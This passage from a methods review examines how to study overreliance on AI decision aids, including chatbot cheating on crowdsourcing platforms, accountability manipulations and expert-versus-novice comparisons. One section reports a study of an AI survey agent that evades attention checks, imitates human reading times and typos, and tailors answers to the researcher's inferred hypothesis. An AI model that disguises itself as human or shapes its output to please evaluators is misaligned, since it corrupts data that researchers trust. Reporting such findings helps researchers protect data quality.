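Xu and Malkin mainly looked for people who copied survey questions and pasted in text from elsewhere. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) compared the length of written answers with the number of keystrokes. The people they flagged scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. In their simulations, this much undetected cheating shrank effects by 10% and increased the necessary sample size by up to 30%.

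In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with the users' Prolific records. About 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The researchers couldn't see the use of other chatbots, so they may have missed some assisted submissions. They also studied only regular ChatGPT users, who may cheat more than the average participant.

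The 1% is an average over more than 127,000 studies, and the rate could be higher in overreliance experiments. About half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning, and workers used ChatGPT more often in studies that paid more. An accuracy bonus on difficult cases may therefore encourage some participants to ask a chatbot instead of thinking harder.

### Agents that take the whole study

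An AI agent can also complete a study with no person involved. Westwood (2025) built one with OpenAI's o4-mini model and reported the results in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (*PNAS*). The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also answered comprehension questions, imitated human reading times and made occasional typos. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17.

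Westwood also found that the agent could infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data that supported it. An agent in an overreliance experiment might therefore follow wrong advice less often when it sees an explanation, because the researcher seems to expect that result.

Westwood showed that agents can pass the checks, but did not show that agents are common in studies. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that an agent would also need a verified account and a believable history on the platform. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged answers looked more like those of old-fashioned bots than those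 of language models. Differences between platforms in the quality of human participants mattered several times more than agents did.

Prolific has a stake in this result. Gordon works there and Rothschild used to advise the company. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific also funded the study and supplied the detection tool. In a test, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that outside researchers can't check the tool because Prolific hasn't given them access.

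### What platforms and researchers can do

Prolific introduced a check for AI-written answers in May 2025 and a check for agents in February 2026. The first looks for behavior such as pasting text and switching tabs. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* gives it a precision of 98.7%, meaning that nearly everyone it flags has used AI, and a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Precision is lower when fewer participants cheat. If 10 in 1,000 participants use AI and the check catches them all, it will also flag about 6 who didn't, which is more than a third of everyone flagged.

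The check for AI-written answers covers only open-ended questions. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, the usual format in overreliance experiments. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 with a recorded payment decision where the instructions had clearly prohibited AI.

Under the terms in Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, researchers get back double the cost of any submission that the company's own bot check flags, but nothing for an agent that passes. Lin (2026) notes in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that nobody has independently tested the platforms' countermeasures against people trying to evade them.

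Researchers can ask participants not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, suspected use fell from 8% to zero, but with only 50 people in each group, the drop could be due to chance. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a later experiment by Veselovsky and others in which up to 24% of participants used language models despite such a request. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) also raises the possibility that warnings give participants the idea of using AI.

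Blocking copy and paste is less promising. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin still suspected at least 27% of participants of using a language model, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Participants can also photograph the screen. It makes more sense to record when participants paste text or switch tabs, with their consent, and to ask them at the end whether they used AI, while promising that the answer won't affect their pay. They may not answer honestly, though, since nobody in Xu and Malkin's Prolific groups admitted to using AI.

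### What a supervised laboratory solves

In a laboratory, the researcher knows who is taking part and can stop them from using phones and other websites. Xu and Malkin noticed that the 88 student volunteers in their pilot didn't browse other websites during the survey, whereas online participants often did. Supervision therefore largely prevents hidden use of chatbots and agents, but it doesn't stop a bored student from accepting every recommendation.

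Testing people in person also adds the cost of supervision to the participants' fees. With six computers, 300 people need 50 supervised sessions. Gordon told Retraction Watch that in-person samples are usually less diverse. A researcher in the room may also make people check the advice more carefully than they would alone, which would lower the overreliance rate for a reason unrelated to the aid.

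A cheaper option is to run most of the experiment online and repeat it with a small supervised group. If both groups respond similarly to a change in design, hidden AI use is unlikely to explain the online result. If they respond differently, the reason is harder to identify, because students and crowdworkers also differ in other ways.

### Whether to keep careless participants

One objection to filtering out careless participants is that people are careless at work too. A tired doctor may accept an AI's recommendation without looking at the scan, and if the recommendation is wrong, the patient may be harmed whether the doctor was inattentive or too trusting. An experiment that removes everyone who clicks through without paying attention may therefore underestimate how often users fail to catch an AI's mistakes.

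Filtering out careless participants can also hide a useful effect. If an explanation works mainly by making such people pause, a researcher who excludes them will find little or no benefit.

But the share of crowdworkers who click through for a quick fee, 15% here, is a poor guide to the share of doctors who click through. The hospital's figure could be 2% or 40%, depending on workload, boredom and the consequences of a mistake. Keeping the careless crowdworkers makes the experiment more realistic only if their share happens to match the hospital's. If a researcher reports both 40.5% for everyone and 30% for attentive participants, a hospital can substitute its own share of careless decisions. For example, if 5% of its decisions are careless, the estimate is 33.5%, assuming that attentive doctors behave like attentive crowdworkers.

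It makes sense to exclude people who fail a check before they see any advice, because they may not know what the task is. Someone who passes that check but then stops reading after 20 good recommendations should stay in the sample. Their attention may have lapsed because the aid seemed reliable, as can happen at work.

The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Lin asks when researchers should treat AI use as a normal part of how people answer questions. If analysts at a company routinely compare the official aid's answers with a chatbot's, an experiment that bans chatbots doesn't represent their work. A researcher could give one group open access to a chatbot, record what they ask it, and compare their overreliance with that of a supervised group without access.

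## Creating consequences other than money

A radiologist who misses a tumor because an AI did not mark it may harm the patient, be sued, lose colleagues' respect or even lose their job. An accuracy bonus reproduces none of these consequences, and it usually treats all mistakes alike, while employers, courts and colleagues may judge a mistake differently depending on whether the person followed the AI or overruled it.

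### Which mistake is easier to defend

Suppose a doctor has looked at a case and thinks the AI's recommendation is right with probability q. The doctor can follow it or overrule it, and one of the two choices is correct. A wrong decision costs the doctor F after following the AI and O after overruling it. Following then has an expected cost of (1 − q)·F and overruling has one of q·O, so the doctor is better off following the AI when

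q ≥ F/(F + O).

If following wrong advice from an AI and overruling correct advice are equally bad for the doctor, the doctor should follow any advice that is more than 50% likely to be right. If overruling correct advice is three times as bad, because a lawyer can ask why the doctor ignored a warning, this threshold falls to 25%. The doctor is then better off following some advice that is probably wrong. If the hospital expects its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes, so that following wrong advice is twice as bad as overruling correct advice, the threshold rises to 67%, and the doctor rejects some advice that is probably right.

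Making both errors twice as serious gives the doctor more reason to check the case but does not change the threshold. Concern for the patient has roughly this effect, because a missed tumor does the same harm whether or not the AI also missed it. Reputation, liability and job security depend on how other people judge the decision, so they can make the doctor more or less likely to follow the AI.

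Bail judges seem to respond to such differences. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's recommendation can cite it in their defense if the release goes badly.

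People may also feel less responsible when a computer suggested the answer. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision aids could weaken their users' sense of moral responsibility. A weaker sense of responsibility lowers F in the formula, even if other people blame the user just as much.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines how bail judges use an algorithm when competitive partisan elections raise the stakes for them. Just before an election, judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterward. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so the paper concludes that electoral scrutiny does not make judges use the algorithm more effectively.

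The judges may have become harsher before an election rather than more deferential to the algorithm. A judge who fears releasing someone who then commits a crime will agree with more recommendations to detain. An election also increases both public attention and the risk of losing the job, so the study can't separate their effects.

### Telling people they will have to explain themselves

Experimenters can ask participants to justify their decisions, which psychologists call accountability. In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, in experiments with students and with professional pilots.

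The students worked on a simplified flight simulation. In the version Skitka describes in *Automation*, they used a joystick to keep a moving target centered while watching a map and a set of gauges. A monitoring aid told them when to press a button, but it sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. The students took part for course credit. They knew the gauges were always right, so they could catch every mistake the aid made by checking them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that holding participants accountable reduced both omission and commission errors.

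Pilots responded differently. In simulated flights in a modern cockpit, the automation gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. The researchers then found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

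This second result does not show that accountability works, because the researchers did not decide at random who would feel accountable. Pilots who are careful by habit may both check more and feel more accountable. Suppose feeling accountable has no effect on errors, and 40 of 100 pilots are careful and make an error in 20% of risky situations, while the other 60 do so in 50%. If 32 of the careful pilots and 18 of the others say they feel accountable, the average error rate is 31% among pilots who feel accountable and 45% among the rest, a gap of 14 points.

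Having just checked everything may also have made some pilots feel more accountable. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the planned one fail, which makes a chance finding more likely. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an early report on two groups of participants, also describes results for people who *perceived* themselves as accountable, so the same caution applies.

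Accountability may still help professionals, even though it had no significant effect among the pilots. Such studies usually include few pilots, so a moderate effect is easy to miss. Pilots also answer for their decisions every working day, so an experimenter's instruction may add less for them than for students. An experiment that finds a benefit among students may therefore overstate what an employer would gain by announcing more reviews.

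Accountability can also make people take in more information without using it better. In an older psychology experiment without a decision aid, accountable participants responded more to useful evidence, but irrelevant details also made their predictions less extreme. With an AI, an accountable person might reject a good recommendation because of an irrelevant detail.

The effect of accountability also depends on what people are accountable for. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* studied more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament that did not involve AI advice. The researchers randomly made some forecasters accountable for being right and others for reasoning well. Accountability for being right improved accuracy more, while accountability for reasoning led forecasters to share knowledge more effectively. An instruction such as "you will have to explain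 your decisions" leaves participants to guess whether the interviewer cares about accuracy or reasoning.

### When an evaluator can see who follows the AI

Workers may also worry about how using AI makes them look. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online job market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. The workers chose a category, saw the AI's recommendation and could switch to it if it differed from their answer. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. Everyone earned $10, and about 30% would get an offer to repeat the job for $20, based partly on scores from an HR specialist.

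Some workers knew the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were right. The others knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist had to look for whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI, so workers had no official reason to avoid using it.

| | Specialist sees only accuracy | Specialist also sees reliance |
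|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, share of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, share of disagreements | 64% | 56% |
| First answers right | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answers right | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers who knew their reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but these answers were hardly any better. They also didn't become better at telling good advice from bad. When Almog randomly undid 14% of the switches in the other group's data, the remaining gain in accuracy almost matched that of the group with visible reliance.

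If the workers cut back on the AI's advice at random, they also followed wrong advice less often. An experimenter who measured only overreliance would then conclude that visibility helped, even though the workers did a worse job. Workers in both groups would have been more accurate on average if they had copied every answer from the AI.

The workers had some reason to expect a penalty. Almog later asked some of those who returned for the second job to score other workers' profiles, and paid them more if they picked people who went on to be accurate. They added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance. In Almog's model, a worker follows the AI when

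own chance of being right ≤ AI's accuracy − expected penalty for relying on it.

Without a penalty, workers should switch to the AI's answer whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own. A penalty of 0.36 lowers that threshold to 49%, so a worker who is 60% sure keeps an answer that is more likely to be wrong than the AI's.

Almog also tried to find out what workers feared their AI use would reveal, by letting them choose one compliment for their public Upwork profile. Of the workers whose reliance had stayed private, 12% chose a compliment about confidence in their own judgment, compared with 26% of those who expected the profile to show whether they had used the AI more than average. This evidence is weaker than the main result because Almog had reminded the second group that heavy reliance might worry future employers.

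Being observed can affect how much people rely on AI even when no job is at stake. In a companion study on Prolific, Almog found that participants followed the AI less when others could see whether they did, although this lowered their chances of a bonus. Doctors may also worry about how relying on AI looks to others. Almog cites a study by Yang et al. (2025) in which physicians judged colleagues who relied on generative AI to have weaker clinical skills.

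Tennis umpires face a different kind of exposure, because an electronic review can overturn their calls in front of a crowd. Almog cites earlier work with colleagues as field evidence that people may change how much effort they make when AI can publicly overrule them. But umpires make their calls before the system gives its answer, so they have no advice to follow, and the evidence can't show whether people would accept an AI's recommendations.

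### Describing a decision as serious

Some experimenters only ask participants to imagine that a lot is at stake. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, had 143 students play a businessperson choosing whether an algorithm or a human expert would carry out a service they offered. The algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the expert 60%. A draw of playing cards decided the outcome, and students could see that the cards matched these odds. They earned €4 if the service succeeded.

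Each student got one of six stories. In the three serious ones (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files), 51% chose the algorithm. In the three milder ones (dating, recipes and weather forecasts), 71% did. The students themselves lost the same amount in every story by choosing the expert.

The stories differ in much more than seriousness, though. People are used to computers forecasting the weather, but at the time of the experiment in 2020, few had ridden in a self-driving car. Students also rated recipe selection at 7.9 out of 10 for seriousness, not far below criminal case files at 8.7.

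In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) told 150 students the same story with different consequences. A company had to choose between advice from a consultant, who was right 60% of the time, and a computer program, which was right 70% of the time. In one version the decision hardly mattered to the company, and in the other a mistake could ruin it. The share of students who chose the consultant was 17% in the first version and 31% in the second (p = 0.056). Based on these numbers, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 27 percentage points.

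Filiz and colleagues found a clearer difference among the 99 business students. Of these students, 12% chose the consultant when little was at stake, compared with 36% when the company's survival was at stake. The researchers suggest that business students may have been more familiar with such decisions. But judging from the totals, the other 51 students showed the opposite pattern, with 7 of 23 choosing the consultant when little was at stake and 6 of 28 when the company's survival was. With groups this small, both patterns could be partly due to chance.

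Both experiments measured whom people chose before seeing any advice, so neither can show whether people would catch a wrong recommendation. A person who prefers human experts for serious matters might still accept an AI's answer after seeing it. The results do suggest that higher stakes don't always lead to more sensible choices, since the students moved away from the option with the better odds.

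### Simulated danger

Researchers at Humboldt University in Berlin used virtual reality to make a mistake feel physically dangerous. In their simulation, ViRTRAS, participants walked across a ramp to repair transmitters on another planet. The ramp was half a meter above the ground in some rounds and 70 meters in others. Before stepping onto it, participants had to work out which protective coating it needed. With the wrong coating, the ramp cracked, and anyone who didn't get back in time fell for 1.5 seconds before the picture turned white.

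Of the 65 people in the analysis, 34 had an aid that gave a full diagnosis and 31 had one that only narrowed down the possibilities. People with the full diagnosis looked up more of the readings needed to verify it at 70 meters than at half a meter. They still checked less than the other group, which couldn't finish the task without looking at the readings. Height had no detectable effect on how much people said they trusted the aid, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change in checking.

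The experiment measured checking but not overreliance, because both aids were always right. Participants knew only that their aid was very reliable and that they should verify it. Everyone worked at both heights, and the contrast may have made the low ramp seem especially safe. The researchers also excluded three people as outliers because they never checked the aid, even though they relied on it most.

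### Choosing a consequence

An experimenter can reproduce parts of what professionals stand to lose, but each method leaves something out.

| Method | What it resembles | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An interview about the decisions | Answering to a supervisor | Participants may never meet the interviewer again |
| A rating that affects future work | Reputation and keeping a job | Participants may try to please the evaluator |
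| A donation that shrinks with each mistake | Harm to others | The harm is small and no one can trace it to a victim |
| A story about grave consequences | Responsibility for a serious case | Participants know it is invented |
| Virtual danger | Risk to one's own body | Doctors and judges rarely face it |

Medical students in the experiment by Wang and colleagues earned donations for a children's charity with their choices. Researchers can also threaten to waste participants' time, but this may be too weak. Sato and colleagues (2020) told some participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly. These participants saw more risk, but overall their performance and their trust in the aid were no different from those of the other participants.

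The consequence should match the research question. If a hospital wants to know what happens when it starts recording how often doctors overrule an AI, the experiment needs an evaluator who can see how often each participant overrules the AI. To study whether people catch mistakes when a patient could be harmed, researchers would do better to keep reliance private and have a charity lose money for each wrong answer. Varying what the evaluator sees, as Almog did, also helps, because if everyone faces the same interview, researchers can't tell whether participants were trying to be right or to look independent.

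Accountability usually helps most when people hear about it before they decide and don't know what their audience wants, according to a review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock cited in Wilkins (2019), *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. People who know what the audience wants can simply provide it instead of thinking harder.

### Ethical limits

Researchers can't let a participant's mistake injure a patient, and even milder consequences can do lasting damage. A university ethics committee worried that Almog's public feedback could hurt workers by disclosing how much they had used the AI. Almog asked the workers whether to include this information and promised to remove it for everyone if anyone objected. About 30% objected, so Almog left it out. The job offers were real, however, and 135 workers accepted one. At $20 each, the jobs cost about $2,700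 on top of the first round of pay, which many research budgets can afford.

The Berlin researchers warned people about the heights in the invitation, turned away anyone with a severe fear of heights and let participants stop at any time. One person stopped after first seeing the view from the high ramp. Such a study therefore leaves out some of the people who would feel the danger most.

Deceiving participants is harder to justify, although it is easier to hide. Wilkins told 20 participants in a computer simulation that they would be interviewed afterward and told the other 20 that nobody was collecting data, yet the thesis reports data from both groups. The groups shared different amounts of resources with a computer partner, but the difference could come from the expected interview, the belief that nothing counted, or both. An experimenter can avoid the deception and the ambiguity by telling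 everyone that the study records their answers and interviewing those who were told to expect it.

### Checking that participants felt the stakes

A consequence can't affect participants who overlook it or don't believe it. Suppose 30% of people feel accountable without any instruction and 50% do after reading one. The instruction has changed how only a fifth of them feel. If feeling accountable lowers overreliance by 15 percentage points, overreliance would differ by only 3 points between people who read the instruction and people who didn't, and most experiments would report no effect.

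The simplest check is to ask participants what will happen after a mistake, as Filiz and colleagues did in the 2026 experiment. Reading times also help, though neither check shows that participants cared about the consequences. Workers in Almog's study spent longer on the page that told them the specialist would see their reliance, but not on the other pages of instructions.

To check whether a consequence mattered to participants, researchers usually ask them for ratings, and the wording of the question is important. Wilkins asked participants how prepared they were to justify their decisions to an interviewer. The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, although their behavior did, possibly because people can feel prepared for an interview they don't expect. A more direct question would be how much they thought about having to explain themselves, or how bad they would have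 felt about a wrong answer.

Asking participants how serious a situation is before they decide can make the stakes more noticeable. The students in the 2023 experiment by Filiz and colleagues rated the seriousness of their story before choosing between the algorithm and the expert, which may have strengthened the story's effect. Researchers can avoid this by collecting the ratings in a pilot with separate participants. In a long study, they should ask more than once because perceived risk can change. People in the Berlin simulation found the high ramp less risky by the last block than after the first.

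Researchers should keep participants who report feeling no stakes. Dropping them after the groups have received different instructions would bias the comparison in the same way as a late attention check. Comparing only those who felt the stakes with those who didn't would repeat the problem with the pilots. The main analysis should compare everyone who received the instruction with everyone who did not. Researchers should report the ratings alongside it to show how well the instruction worked.

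## Choosing between students, crowdworkers and professionals

A bonus or the prospect of an interview can make participants try harder, but it can't give them professional skills such as reading an X-ray. Researchers studying how doctors or pilots use an aid therefore have to decide whether students or crowdworkers can stand in for these professionals.

### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

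In the student experiment that Skitka describes, half of the 80 undergraduates had the monitoring aid and half did not. Over eight short flights, they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. The aid failed to announce six of these events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six unannounced events | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
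| Followed, of the six wrong instructions | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. On average, these students estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that the aid was nearly perfect doesn't explain why they followed it. Keeping the joystick on target took constant attention, so checking the gauges every time took effort. Students who usually skipped the check could still do well, and those with the aid handled more events correctly overall than those without it.

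Aviation Today, a trade publication, describes a study in which professional pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and received a false alert of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, yet nearly all shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterward, they said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots similar opportunities for error and found that the pilots also tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there.

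Nearly all pilots followed the false alert, while students followed 65% of wrong instructions, but these figures don't show that pilots rely on automation more. The pilots were responding to a single emergency, and the students to six routine prompts to press a button. A pilot who ignores a real fire may lose the aircraft, so it can make sense for a pilot to act on weaker evidence than a student would need. The researchers had also told the students that the gauges were always right, an assurance pilots never have in flight. Training did not prevent commission errors among the pilots, but these figures don't show whether it made such errors less common.

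Omission errors allow a slightly better comparison, because some researchers also measured how often people miss the same kind of problem without an aid. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students in their last two years of study prescribed medicines for nine invented patients in return for two movie vouchers. Each patient's list included one medicine dangerous for that patient. In a third of the cases, the prescribing software failed to flag it and warned against a safe medicine instead. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI and clinical reasoning, including an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service.

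| Participants | Problem | Missed without an aid | Missed when the aid did not report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | Event in a simulated flight | 3% | 41% |
| Medical students | Dangerous prescription | 49% | 78% |
| Screening readers | Cancer on a mammogram | 29% | 61% |

In all three groups, the share of missed problems was 29 to 38 percentage points higher when an aid failed to report them. The increases are probably similar by coincidence, since noticing a gauge has little in common with finding a tumor that an AI overlooked. But the result for the screening readers makes it hard to argue that only students stop looking when an aid reports nothing.

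The medical students made many commission errors too. They left out a safe medicine in 64% of cases with a false warning, compared with 7% of cases without warnings. The researchers had told them to check each warning against a drug reference built into the software.

### Comparing experience levels on the same task

The effect of experience is easier to see when everyone does the same task. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

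| Radiologists | Correct ratings after right advice | Correct ratings after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many images correctly as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half wrong.

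Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged not measuring how well the radiologists did without the AI, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the groups comes from resisting bad advice. For example, on the 12 images with wrong advice, the very experienced radiologists might have got 70% right alone and the inexperienced ones 45%. The advice would then have lowered both groups' accuracy by about 25 points, and experience would have offered no protection against it. Sánchez adds that the advice was wrong far more often than advice from systems in clinical use.

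In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, once with an AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. This share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

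The three groups did about equally well without the AI, so differences in skill at spotting aneurysms can't easily explain why they reacted so differently to it. This is the clearest evidence here that experience itself can help people resist wrong advice. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings, probably by three people, so one unusually stubborn reader could account for much of the difference.

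A much larger study, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), found a weaker pattern. In it, 259 Swedish medical students and primary care physicians diagnosed ear infections from 21 photographs of eardrums, then saw the same photographs again with advice that the researchers had made up. The table gives the results for the three photographs on which the advice was wrong.

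| Participants | Right without advice | Right with wrong advice | Right diagnoses given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | about 58% |
| Up to 5 years' experience | 40% | 24% | about 55% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | about 52% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | about 47% |

In a study by Hedman and colleagues, the accuracy of the most experienced physicians fell by 20 points after incorrect advice, slightly more than any other group's. Hedman and colleagues conclude that the advice did not mislead these physicians, whose score for automation bias was 0.9, just below the cutoff of 1. But this score is the number of correct diagnoses that people gave up after incorrect advice, divided by the number they kept, so these physicians gave up nearly half of theirs.

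The most experienced physicians were 19 points more accurate than the students after seeing wrong advice, but they had been 21 points more accurate before seeing it. Across all participants, 70% of the wrong final diagnoses on the three photographs with wrong advice came from people who were already wrong before they saw the advice.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers found injuries and disease on X-rays of arms and hands. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, students reported changing their minds 33% of the time and radiographers 19%. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 points among radiographers.

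The difference in how often participants changed their minds is more convincing than the difference in accuracy. Each participant saw only three examinations, chosen at random from a set of 21. The AI was wrong on nine of the 21, so the average participant saw wrong advice about once. The radiographers also got only 57% of yes-or-no diagnoses right before seeing any advice, so they weren't showing much expertise.

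Some results are less certain than they look because they rest on very few decisions. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an AI gave the wrong answer about whether a child had autism, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%. The percentages and the study's design suggest that these figures come from four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians.

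### When novices follow too much and experts too little

The tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?* compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from Prolific. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, and the AI they used was right in 16 of every 20 cases. The table compares the two groups when they worked alone and when they saw the AI's answer without an explanation.

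| | Tutors | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Overreliance | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Underreliance | 20.6% | 13.4% |

The tutors overrelied less, but they also rejected more of the AI's right answers. They followed 79% of right advice and 66% of wrong advice, a difference of 13 points. The Prolific participants followed 87% and 76%, a difference of 11 points. The tutors were therefore hardly any better at telling good advice from bad, and mostly followed the AI less. Because the AI was right 80% of the time, following it less made them somewhat less accurate.

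The difference in overreliance between tutors and Prolific participants also depended on what the screen showed. When the AI explained its answer in words, tutors followed 75% of wrong advice and Prolific participants followed 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Separating experience from skill, task and recruitment

Experts can overrely on AI less than novices just because they notice more mistakes, even when both groups are equally willing to contradict the AI once they notice one. If people notice a wrong recommendation with probability d, and reject it with probability r once they have noticed, they follow wrong advice at a rate of 1 − d·r. For example, if experts notice 80% of mistakes, novices notice 40%, and both reject three quarters of the mistakes they notice, experts follow 40% of wrong advice and novices follow 70%.

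The same difference in skill can change the effect of a new design. If a warning gets everyone to reject every mistake they notice, overreliance falls by 20 points among the experts but only 10 among the novices. A study on crowdworkers would then understate how much the warning helps doctors. An explanation that makes mistakes easier to notice could instead help novices more. If it raises their chance of noticing a mistake from 40% to 60%, their overreliance falls by 15 points, while experts who would have noticed those mistakes anyway gain nothing.

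To tell participants' skill from their willingness to follow advice, researchers need to know how well they do without the aid. They can then count how often people give up a right answer, as Hedman and colleagues' data allow. They should also check whether the cases with wrong advice are harder than the others. In the eardrum study, participants working alone got 41% right on the photographs that later came with wrong advice and 67% on the rest. In the radiography study, they got 62% right where the AI was wrong and 49% where it was right. The AI's mistakes would therefore seem easier to catch in the radiography study, even if participants in both studies were equally skeptical.

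Most crowdworkers can't read a mammogram, so researchers have to give them an easier task. Any difference from a study of doctors could then come from either the participants or the task. The tutoring researchers avoided this problem by first teaching everyone what makes praise effective. Both groups then did about equally well without the AI, which made the comparison fairer. But the training may also have removed some of the advantage that experienced tutors would normally have.

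Professionals who volunteer may not be typical of their profession. Rainey and colleagues recruited participants through social media and a radiology congress, and about half of them worked or studied in Northern Ireland. About 43% of all participants viewed the images on a mobile phone, and only 3% used the kind of workstation on which hospitals display X-rays. Radiographers can't use all of their skill when they look at a fracture on a phone. Hedman and colleagues recruited physicians at their regular training meetings, which probably attract a more typical group than an open call.

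Experienced people are also usually older. Physicians with more than a decade in practice trained at a different time from today's students, and those who were bad at the job may have left it. In the tutoring experiment, though, the supposed experts were younger than the novices, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. Some of the apparent effect of expertise could therefore come from age, or from how people use Prolific.

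### A pattern found in both crowdworkers and radiologists

Researchers can also ask whether the same traits predict who benefits from AI in both populations. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people from Prolific to view 160 photographs of faces and estimate how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. They chose this task partly because it needs no training. Participants earned $5 and could win another $5, with better chances if they reported their beliefs honestly. Some saw an AI's estimate in half of the rounds.

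Caplin and colleagues measured ability as accuracy without the AI, and calibration as the gap between people's average confidence and their accuracy. Someone who is 90% confident on average but right 75% of the time is off by 15 points. People with low ability gained more from the AI. Among people of equal ability, those who were better calibrated gained more, probably because they knew better when they needed help. An increase of one standard deviation in calibration raised the average gain by 20%.

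Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists, using public data from an experiment in which they read chest X-rays with and without AI. Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five expert radiologists on whether each of 15 findings was present. Average accuracy rose 0.52 percentage points with the AI, from 90.1% to 90.6%.

To avoid counting the same lucky or unlucky reading twice, Martin measured each radiologist's traits on all cases except the one used to calculate the gain. With calibration held fixed, a radiologist who was one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.685 points less from the AI (p = 0.005). With accuracy held fixed, one who was one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.493 points more (p = 0.026). Adding these coefficients to the average gain produces the following rough predictions:

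| Accuracy without AI | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
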